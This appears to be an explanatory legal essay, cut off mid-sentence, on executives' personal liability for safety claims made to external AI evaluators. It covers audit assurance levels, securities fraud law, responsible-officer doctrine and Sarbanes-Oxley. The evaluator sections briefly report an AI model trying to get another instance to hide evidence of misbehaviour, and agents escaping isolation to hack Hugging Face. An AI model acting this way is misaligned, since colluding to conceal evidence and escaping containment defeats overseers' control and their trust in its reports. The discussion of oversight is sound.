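# Personal liability of executives for safety claims made to external evaluators of AI systems

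## What developers tell outside evaluators, and what personal liability means

Companies that build advanced AI systems increasingly let external evaluators, such as research groups, auditors and government institutes, test their models and inspect their safety practices. No evaluator sees everything, so every assessment depends partly on representations, which are statements of fact, knowledge or opinion that the company intends the evaluator to rely on. The person who approves these statements is often an officer, a senior executive with authority to act for the company, such as its chief executive or head of safety. If a statement is false, the company may face legal consequences. The officer may face personal liability, which is legal responsibility as an individual, in addition to the company's or instead of it.

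### Who the evaluators are

The best-known research group evaluating AI models is METR, a nonprofit that tests how far they can carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations since GPT-4 in March 2023. METR did most of them in partnership with the developer, but it tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. It accepts no payment for evaluations, though developers have given it access to models and free use of them. Two other groups are Apollo Research, which tests models for strategic deception, and SecureBio, which tests them for biological risks. Commercial firms also do evaluations. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) reported that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it from inside, although the two already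 run a joint business group.

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do similar testing under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had given them early access, which helped them understand how the system was built.

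A compliance auditor has the narrower task of comparing what a company does with a law, a technical standard or the company's own published policy. The auditor reads documents, most of them written by the company, more than it runs experiments. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent external auditors, but Tom's Guide noted that this oversight is voluntary.

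### What they take on trust

An evaluator usually sends tasks to a model and receives its answers through a connection called an API. It can rarely tell from the answers alone which version of the model produced them. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators often receive one before training ends. In *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, Apollo Research reports testing "a near-final checkpoint" of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which it calls representative of the model. Whether it was representative depends on what OpenAI changed afterwards, and OpenAI is far better placed than Apollo to know that.

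Evaluators also need to know whether a model's safeguards are on. A released model normally runs behind classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. An evaluator needs these filters off to measure what the model itself can do, and on to measure how safe the product is. An evaluator who wrongly believed they were off would mistake the filters' blocking for a lack of ability in the model. OpenAI says that UK AISI switched off the cyber classifiers of the models it was examining in a test that began on 25 July 2026. METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its June 2026 evaluation.

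A developer's record of incidents is the hardest thing for an outside evaluator to check. OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR counted this disclosure in OpenAI's favour because it reasoned that monitoring able to catch fairly open misconduct would probably catch worse. That argument depends on OpenAI's list being reasonably complete, and METR had no independent list to compare it with.

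In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The allegations remain unproven, and because they concern what OpenAI told the public, they do not establish that it misled an evaluator.

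Evaluators sometimes state publicly which developer claims they relied on. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR listed five assumptions behind its risk assessment, each with a summary of what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed them to be true. It judged the risk low partly because it estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 42 minutes. That estimate could have been too low if OpenAI had suppressed the relevant capabilities.

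METR had introduced the practice a few months earlier. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered for GPT-5. METR treated the answers as evidence in their own right, saying that they increased its confidence in its own measurements.

Readers of the published reports cannot always see that evidence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR let each company redact the information it had supplied and withdraw silently before approving that information for publication. Few readers could catch a false representation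 made under such terms.

### How reliance falls as access deepens

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses this dependence by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how confident an auditor can be and which assumptions remain untested. Ordinary inputs at the lowest level include written representations and attestations about training, which direct evidence replaces at higher levels.

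| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's word | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions; limited internal information | Heavy: the auditor takes representations largely at face value | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems or training runs |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; partial access to model internals, logs and incident records; staff interviews | Reduced: conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but the auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
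| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to models; authority to examine any system or decision | Slight: the auditor directly verifies every material part of the safety argument | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Close to none: the audit assumes that the company may try to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

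Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They loosely estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels were not yet feasible, but they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

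The division between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most for liability. At AAL-2 and below, an auditor may find honest mistakes but will probably miss deliberate deception, so the evaluator's methods do little to deter an officer from lying. Any deterrent at those levels has to come from conscience, reputation, colleagues who might speak up, or the law.

A true statement can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but never examine a riskier internal model. Or the company might change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so an accurate finding no longer describes the system in use.

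Outside evaluators' access has deepened unevenly since January 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. The researchers cannot see customer data, details of model architecture, or material covered by legal privilege. The exclusion for legal privilege could matter for incidents, because companies often investigate serious ones through their lawyers. On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, this access looks like more than AAL-2 in some respects but falls short of AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine everything.

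OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI choose which employees the assessors may interview and withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes a further term that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides "formal attestation". If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Whoever gives an attestation makes a representation that Apollo, and then the public, relies on. Closer access can therefore increase the number of formal statements the company makes, while also giving the evaluator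 more ways to check them.

### The company and the officer

In the United States and England, a company is generally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and so is the employee who commits them. Senior rank alone does not normally make an officer liable for a colleague's misconduct. The claimant or prosecutor usually has to show that the officer made or approved the false statement or took part in the deception, unless a statute places the duty on whoever holds the post.

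Liability may be civil or criminal, and one false statement can lead to both. In a civil case, a private party or a public authority asks a court for compensation, a financial penalty, or an order to do or stop doing something. Whoever brings the case usually needs to show only that their account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it can seek imprisonment if the defendant is a person.

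California's civil suit against OpenAI accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, in part through misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The state seeks court orders and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later. No executive is a named defendant. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

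### Degrees of fault

Whether an officer is liable for a false statement often depends on their state of mind. Suppose a chief executive signs a report to a regulator stating that a model passed a security test, when the model failed it. The law recognises several degrees of fault, and signing that report could involve any of them.

- Strict liability requires no fault: she checked the result with care, the laboratory's records were wrong, and she is liable anyway.
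- Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take: she signs without asking to see the result.
- Recklessness means ignoring a danger of misleading others that was known, or so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it: an engineer warns her that the model probably failed, and she signs without looking into it.
- Knowledge means awareness that the statement is false: she has read the failed result.
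- Wilfulness, in most criminal statutes on false statements, means acting in the knowledge that the conduct is unlawful: she has read the failed result and knows that it is illegal to misreport it.

Securities fraud law, which covers deceiving investors, requires proof of scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness.

The standard of fault matters a great deal in a large organisation, where senior people learn most things from subordinates. A knowledge standard can favour executives who ask few questions, although courts often treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. Under a negligence standard, executives can be liable if they should have asked, but honest people can also face claims over mistakes that look careless only in hindsight.

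### Who pays

An officer found liable may not have to pay personally, because the company or its insurer may cover the cost. Indemnification means the company pays an officer's legal costs, settlements or judgments. Directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against officers over their work, and it matters most when the company cannot pay or is not legally allowed to. Company law commonly allows indemnification only if the officer acted in good faith, and insurers usually exclude deliberate fraud once a final court ruling has established it. Protection therefore tends to be stronger for carelessness than for lies, and neither arrangement can spare an officer a prison sentence.

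### A hypothetical letter

Financial auditors have long collected a management representation letter, in which a company's management confirms that what it has told the auditor is complete and true. (The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 later required chief executives of US public companies to certify financial reports personally.) OpenAI's assurances to METR resemble such a letter in substance. Imagine, then, that the head of safety at an AI developer signs one and sends it to an outside evaluator shortly before releasing a new model. It contains three statements:

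(a) The model we have supplied to you is the one we will release.

(b) We have disclosed to you all incidents known to the company.

(c) Our safeguards reduce the risk from this model to an acceptable level.

Statement (a) is a factual claim that an evaluator with enough access could test by comparing the model it received with the model customers later use. Brundage and colleagues expect this check from AAL-2 upwards. The statement is also about the future, since engineers may alter the model after the head of safety has signed.

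Whether statement (b) is true depends on what the company knew, and therefore on whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer, for example, may have seen a strange log entry and told nobody. The word "incidents" also needs a definition, because a company that counts only successful break-ins will list fewer than one that counts every attempt.

Statement (c) is an opinion. It rests on facts, such as how often the filters failed in tests, but whether a risk is acceptable can't be measured. Two specialists could read the same results and honestly disagree. The head of safety could also sign the statement without believing it.

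## Fraud, signatures and responsible officers before 2002

US law on false corporate statements grew largely out of the stock market crash of 1929. Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933 to govern the sale of new shares and bonds to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act in 1934 to govern later trading in them. The main fraud provision of the 1934 Act makes officers liable if they deceive investors. Officers who sign a company's offering documents can also be liable under the 1933 Act for errors in them, even if they did not mean to deceive anyone. Food and drug law developed a harsher rule, under which courts can convict officers because of the post they hold.

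### Deceiving investors

Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act prohibits deceptive devices in the purchase or sale of securities where they break the rules of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC adopted the most important of those rules, Rule 10b-5, in 1942. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) recounts that SEC staff drafted the rule in a day, after hearing that a company president was telling shareholders that business was bad, when it was in fact very good, and buying their shares cheaply.

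Paragraph (a) of the rule prohibits schemes to defraud. Paragraph (b) prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a statement misleading. Paragraph (c) prohibits any practice that operates as a fraud. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important.

US courts have allowed private lawsuits under Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 since 1946, although neither mentions them. An investor who sues an officer must prove a material falsehood or omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance on the falsehood or omission, and a loss that it caused. The SEC can also sue, and does not have to prove reliance or loss.

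The justices decided in *Hochfelder* that negligence is not enough. Leston Nay was president of First Securities, a small Chicago brokerage, and owned 92% of its stock. From 1942 to 1966 he persuaded customers to invest in high-yielding "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst audited the brokerage for most of that time without noticing. Nay allowed nobody else to open his mail, even when he was away, and his customers later argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this rule and then the fraud. The fraud came to light only in 1968, when Nay killed himself and left a note. The customers sued the auditor for "inexcusable negligence" and expressly did not accuse it of dishonesty.

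The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the auditor by six votes to two. Justice Powell reasoned that words such as "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance" describe deliberate conduct. He rejected the SEC's argument that investors suffer the same harm whether someone misleads them deliberately or carelessly, because that logic would also make people liable for wholly blameless conduct. He added that where Congress had let investors sue over carelessness in the 1933 Act, it had also imposed limits, including a short deadline. If section 10(b) covered carelessness too, investors could escape those limits by bringing the same claims under it. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that negligence can harm an investor just as much as deception can.

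By the same rule, a company's own officer does not commit fraud under section 10(b) by carelessly passing on a false statement. Powell left open whether recklessness would be enough.

### What counts as reckless

A year later, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, gave a widely used answer in *Sundstrand Corporation v. Sun Chemical Corporation* (1977). Sundstrand had been negotiating a merger with Standard Kollsman Industries (SKI). Henry Meers was a director of SKI and the broker for the deal, which would have earned his firm $150,000. When Sundstrand's president estimated that SKI would earn $1.16 a share in 1968, Meers agreed that this was reasonable. SKI instead lost 15 cents a share.

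Meers had kept quiet about a serious dispute on SKI's board. Another director, James Burke, had challenged the company's accounting in a formal report. Burke had also asked Ernst & Ernst for a second opinion, and the firm too thought the practices questionable. The board discussed the matter at about 25 meetings, and Meers himself kept asking about the costs in question.

The judges took their definition of recklessness from an Oklahoma trial court. It required the omission to be "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" and to create a known or obvious danger of misleading others. Meers denied knowing of the danger. The judges held that any reasonable person in his position would have known of it, but said that he would not have been liable if he had genuinely forgotten about the reports, however inexcusably. They ruled this out because, at a board meeting on 2 January 1969,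 Burke had asked in front of Meers whether Sundstrand knew about the reports, and SKI's chairman, John Huarisa, had said that it did not. They concluded that Meers must have made a conscious decision to say nothing.

Recklessness under this definition is much closer to intent than to carelessness. Evidence of a specific warning can be decisive, because it makes it hard to believe that the defendant didn't know or forgot. For an executive at an AI company, an engineer's email about a failed safety test might be the same kind of warning that Burke's question was for Meers.

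Sundstrand proved recklessness, but the Seventh Circuit cut the trial judge's award from nearly $6.3 million, including interest, to $334,785 plus interest. Most of the original award was for a block of SKI shares that Sundstrand bought after calling off the merger. Sundstrand completed that purchase because its own lawyer wrongly said that it had to, and by then it knew enough about SKI's troubles to walk away. The court allowed only the sum that the deception had committed Sundstrand to paying.

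### When the SEC can sue without proving scienter

In *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), the SEC argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it should not have to prove scienter when it was asking only for an injunction, a court order against future violations. Peter Aaron supervised the sales staff of a New York brokerage. Two of the salesmen were telling customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would soon be selling a new small car. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plan and was losing money. Its lawyer telephoned Aaron twice to complain. Aaron promised that the false statements would stop, but he only told one of the salesmen about the complaint and directed him to contact the lawyer.

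The U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, whatever remedy it seeks. For section 17(a) of the 1933 Act, which prohibits fraud by sellers of securities, the Court held that the requirement depends on the paragraph. Paragraph (1) covers any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", wording that the Court thought implied intent. Paragraph (2) covers obtaining money or property by means of an untrue statement of material fact, and paragraph (3) covers practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. The Court found no state-of-mind requirement in either, so the SEC can use them against someone who was merely negligent. Most lower courts have held that private investors cannot sue under section 17(a).

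The ruling on section 10(b) did not help Aaron, because the trial judge had already found that he knew the sales claims were false and intentionally failed to stop them. When the case returned to the Second Circuit appeals court in New York, the judges relied on that finding to uphold the injunction in *Securities And Exchange Commission v. Peter E. Aaron*. Supervisors who never speak to an investor can therefore violate section 10(b) if they knowingly let their staff keep lying.

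### Getting a fraud claim into court

Investors who suspect an officer of fraud rarely have proof of what the officer knew. Before 1995 they could sue on thinner allegations and then demand the company's internal documents. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed that year to curb abusive lawsuits, requires investors to include in their opening complaint detailed facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. It also generally stops them from demanding documents until a judge has decided whether the complaint is good enough.

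In a 2007 case against Tellabs, an equipment manufacturer, the Supreme Court explained that a strong inference of fraudulent intent must be "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference of nonfraudulent intent" (Timothy Bishop, *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd*, 2007). The judge reads all the allegations together and compares the fraudulent explanation with innocent ones (Gibson Dunn, 2007), and the claimant meets the standard if they are equally compelling. The rule still favours officers whose companies keep their internal warnings private, because claimants need leaks, former employees or a regulator's findings to show that there was a warning.

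### Who makes a statement, and who spreads it

Several people may work on a corporate statement before one of them signs it. In *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide which of them a private investor can sue for making the statement. Shareholders alleged that the prospectuses of Janus Investment Fund, a mutual fund, contained false statements. A separate company, Janus Capital Management, had helped prepare the prospectuses.

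The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the management company had not made the statements, because the fund had the final say over them. The maker of a statement is the person or body with "ultimate authority" over its content and whether to publish it. Cooley's *Supreme Court limits 10b5 liability to companies and company officials making statements* notes that, under the opinion, a document's attribution of a statement to someone is strong evidence that this person alone made it. Signatures therefore matter a good deal even in fraud cases.

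The decision might have protected everyone except the signatory, but the Supreme Court narrowed that protection in Lorenzo v. SEC (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, sent two emails telling investors that a client company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew it had almost none. His boss had supplied the wording, so Lorenzo was not the maker of the statement. The Court still held him liable, by six votes to two. Someone who knowingly sends out another person's lie, intending to deceive, takes part in a fraudulent scheme under paragraph (a) of Rule 10b-5 and a fraudulent practice under paragraph (c).

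Suppose an AI company's head of safety drafts a false passage for investors and the chief executive signs it. The chief executive has made the statement and is liable if she acted with scienter. The head of safety has not made it, but may be liable if he also sends it to investors knowing that it is false. If he only drafted it, private investors would struggle to sue him, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that they cannot use section 10(b) against people who merely help with a fraud. Congress has since given the SEC power to pursue people who help knowingly or recklessly.

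### Signing a registration statement

A company that wants to sell securities to the public must normally file a registration statement, a document describing its business, finances and risks. Its chief executive, its senior finance and accounting officers and most of its directors must sign it. If the document contains a material falsehood or omission, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue the company, the signatories, the directors, the underwriters who sold the securities, and any expert, such as an accountant, for the part that the expert prepared.

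The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hochfelder*, the individuals have a due diligence defence if they can show that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe that the statements were true. This is in effect a negligence standard. Officers need not have investigated passages that an outside expert vouched for, so long as they had no reasonable ground to doubt them.

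Unlike defendants in an ordinary negligence claim, officers sued under section 11 must prove their own care. For example, a chief executive might sign a registration statement reporting that a product passed a safety test that it had failed, and have no record of what she saw or asked before signing. An investor suing her under Rule 10b-5 would probably lose, because he has no evidence that she knew of the failure or ignored an obvious danger. He would probably win under section 11, because she could not prove that she had checked. He would have to show only that the statement was false and material and that he bought securities issued under it, usually without proving that he had read it.

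Section 11 therefore gives officers a reason to ask questions and keep a record of the answers. Courts have expected more of insiders than of outsiders. In *Feit v. Leasco*, a 1971 case that the Supreme Court cited in *Hochfelder*, the underwriters proved due diligence over a misleading registration statement, but the directors who were also company officers did not.

Congress limited the scheme in other ways. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the falsehood, and within three years of the offering. A court can require them to post a bond for the other side's legal costs, a provision Congress added in 1934 partly to discourage people from suing only to extract a settlement. Section 11 also covers only registration statements, so an officer who makes the same false claim in a speech or a letter does not have to prove her diligence under it.

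Congress set a more lenient rule for the reports that companies later file with the SEC. Under section 18 of the 1934 Act, investors who relied on a false statement in a filed document can sue the people who made it, but defendants are not liable if they prove that they acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. An early draft would also have required them to show reasonable care, but Congress dropped that requirement after accountants objected that it would make them liable for honest errors of judgment. An officer who honestly believed a false statement but failed to investigate it could avoid liability under section 18 but not under section 11, although both provisions put the burden of proof on her.

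### Controlling the person who lied

Section 20(a) of the 1934 Act makes anyone who controls a wrongdoer liable along with them, including officers who neither made nor signed a false statement. A claimant has to prove that the controlled person or company violated the Act and that the defendant had control. The defendant can avoid liability by proving that she acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Some appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, also require claimants to provide evidence that the defendant culpably took part.

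Section 15 of the 1933 Act does the same for violations of section 11, with a slightly different defence. To qualify for it, the controlling person must not have known the facts behind the violation or had reasonable ground to believe they existed.

Huarisa was liable in *Sundstrand* on both grounds. The trial judge found that he had misrepresented SKI's earnings deliberately or at best recklessly, and that he controlled SKI, where he was chairman and president. He had died by the time of the appeal, and his executors did not dispute that he had controlled it.

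Control-person liability helps claimants most when they can prove that the company committed fraud but can't prove what its chief executive knew. The executive's liability is still far from automatic. Honest ignorance will often be a defence, and the claim fails if the claimant can't prove a violation by someone else.

### Punishing officers who did not know

In food and drug law, by contrast, honest ignorance may not protect an officer even from a criminal conviction. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a crime to ship contaminated food or mislabelled drugs between states. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew anything was wrong.

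Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them under its own label. Prosecutors charged both him and the company over shipments of mislabelled and substandard drugs. He had played no personal part in the shipments. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, who was fined and put on probation. An appeals court threw out his conviction because it thought Congress had meant to punish only the company.

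In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the crime extends to everyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment. He acknowledged that this could be hard on individuals, but thought Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on consumers who could not protect themselves. He left it to prosecutors, judges and juries to decide which employees qualified. The dissenters objected that criminal guilt should be personal and that Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

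United States v. Park (1975) tested the doctrine on a much larger organisation. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Park about the problem. He consulted the company's legal vice-president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and found improvements but also more signs of rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, arguing that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted and could have done nothing more useful. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

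The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore or had personally done anything wrong. An officer can raise the defence that she was powerless to prevent the violation, and prosecutors must then prove otherwise. Park had already had warning from the Philadelphia inspection that his system was failing, so delegation was a weak excuse.

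The prison sentences in United States v. DeCoster (2016) raised a larger constitutional problem than a $250 fine. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 its eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made about 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers. Their plea agreements stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

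The DeCosters appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa. They argued that constitutional due process forbids imprisoning people for a crime they neither committed personally nor knew about. The court rejected the argument two to one. Judge Murphy reasoned that the men were going to prison for their own failure to prevent or fix the problem, not for what their employees had done. She also thought that three months was a fairly short sentence, and that the law had long allowed Congress to omit the requirement to prove knowledge from minor offences meant to protect public health.

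The judges disagreed about whether the doctrine requires any fault. Judge Gruender, whose vote decided the case, thought it requires negligence, and he upheld the sentences because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. They had known of earlier positive tests for salmonella in their barns. Judge Beam, dissenting, found no precedent for imprisoning someone without proof of a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the question remains open for an officer who took every reasonable precaution.

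All three prosecutions were based on the condition of the goods, not on anything the officers had said about them. If a comparable law existed for AI, an executive could be guilty because her company released a dangerous model, even if everything she told evaluators was true.

| Model | Which officers are liable | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What the officer can prove in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
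| Securities fraud: section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Those who make a false statement, knowingly spread it or take part in a fraudulent scheme | Investors or the SEC; federal prosecutors for wilful violations | A material falsehood or other deception connected with a securities transaction, and scienter; investors must also prove reliance and loss | No special defence: the claimant has the burden of proving scienter |
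| Signature: section 11 | Those who sign a registration statement, and all directors | Buyers of the securities | A material falsehood or omission in the registration statement; no proof of fault | Reasonable investigation and reasonable belief that the statement was true |
| Responsible corporate officer: food and drug law | Those whose position gave them the power to prevent or correct the violation | Federal prosecutors | A violation, the officer's authority over it and a failure to prevent or correct it, all beyond reasonable doubt; no proof of knowledge | Evidence that she was powerless to prevent it, which prosecutors must then disprove |

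## The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications and the rule against misleading auditors, 2002 to 2016

Enron, a Houston energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made losses look like profits. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's chief executive until August 2001, told a congressional committee that he was not an accountant and had thought the company was healthy when he left.

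Chief executives already signed annual reports on behalf of their companies before 2002, but anyone who accused one of them of fraud had to prove scienter, which was hard when the executive had read little and asked few questions. Congress passed the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* in July 2002 with three votes against. Sections 302 and 906 require chief executives and finance chiefs to certify reports personally. Section 303 protects auditors from deception and pressure, and section 304 makes the same two officers repay some of their earnings if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts.

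### What the two officers certify

Section 302 covers companies that file regular reports with the SEC. Under the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, the chief executive and the finance chief must each certify six things in every annual and quarterly report:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading.
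3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results.
4. The signing officers are responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have recently evaluated them, and have reported their conclusions.
5. They have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.
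6. They have indicated in the report whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

Internal controls are the routines a company uses to record its business accurately and catch errors, such as having a second person approve each payment. The SEC prescribes the wording of the certification, and officers may not change it on their own.

The words "based on the officer's knowledge" make the second and third items much weaker than a guarantee. Suppose the manager of a foreign subsidiary invents $20 million of sales and fools everyone at head office. The annual report is false, but the chief executive can truthfully certify that she knows of nothing untrue in it. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers documents for selling new securities, she would have to prove that she had investigated to avoid liability. Section 302 gives investors no comparable claim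 over annual and quarterly reports.

Investors also usually cannot treat the signature alone as evidence of fraud. In Garfield v. NDC Health Corporation (2006), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that a false certification supports an inference of scienter only if the officer had reason to know, or should have suspected from glaring irregularities or other warning signs, that the accounts were wrong. If the signature were enough, investors could plead fraud against the officers of every company that corrected its accounts, and the strict pleading rules Congress adopted in 1995 would have little effect.

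### Why "I did not know" is a weaker defence

The fourth item has no such qualification about knowledge. It concerns the officer's own work, and she knows whether she did it. If a chief executive certifies that she evaluated the controls but never did, she can't defend that statement by saying that a subordinate hid the invented sales from her.

The SEC brought a case of this kind in 2014 against Marc Sherman, chief executive of QSGI, a computer-equipment company in Florida. The lawyer Cydney Posner reported that the SEC accused him of falsely stating that he had taken part in the yearly evaluation of financial controls required by Section 404 of the Act. The SEC also alleged that he was not familiar with the framework used for the evaluation. It could make this charge without showing that he had invented a sale or changed a figure.

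The duty also makes it harder for the officer to avoid bad news. Working controls bring warnings to her, and she cannot truthfully certify a report she knows is wrong. If the controls fail, the evaluation should reveal it, and she must tell the auditor. An executive who wants to stay ignorant must therefore neglect the evaluation or misreport its result, and either may leave evidence.

This does not make the officer liable for every failure. Employees who collude can defeat sensible controls, and she may have honestly judged a system sound that later proved flawed. Whether controls are "effective" is partly a matter of opinion. A claimant who proves that the controls failed must still show that the officer's account of designing and evaluating them was false.

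### Signatures below the top

The chief executive of a large company cannot personally check thousands of transactions, so companies adopted sub-certification, in which subordinates sign internal statements that the top officers rely on. The Act does not mention this practice. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide written while companies were still working out their procedures, treats preparing for the signatures as a separate task.

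The chain usually starts a few weeks before a report is due. The finance manager of each division confirms that its figures are complete, that he knows of no fraud, and that he has listed any unusual contracts. He notes anything he cannot confirm as an exception. Regional managers collect these statements and sign their own, and a committee of lawyers and accountants reviews the exceptions and decides which the report should disclose. The chief executive and chief financial officer see the results before they sign.

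Sub-certification helps an honest officer because it records that she asked and what people told her. The same record can also hurt her. If a divisional manager writes that a customer disputes a $5 million bill, and the committee passes this on, she can hardly claim later that nobody warned her. Sub-certification doesn't remove her own legal duty, since she cannot delegate the certification under either section 302 or section 906.

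The two sections name only certain officers, but people below them can still be liable under other rules. SEC Rule 13b2-1 prohibits anyone, including a clerk, from falsifying a company's accounting records.

Even when every manager signs, sub-certification can also miss problems. A manager who signs the same form every quarter may stop reading it, and if the questions are narrow, managers can answer them without disclosing a problem they know about. An AI developer's head of safety would have the same difficulty if asked to sign the earlier hypothetical letter to an evaluator, because she would need the training team to confirm which model the evaluator had received and the security team to confirm the list of incidents.

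### The criminal certificate

Section 906 requires a second certificate, which goes with every periodic report that contains financial statements. The chief executive and finance chief state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of the 1934 Act and fairly presents the company's finances. This statement carries no "based on my knowledge" wording, but the crime does depend on knowledge. The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* have two levels:

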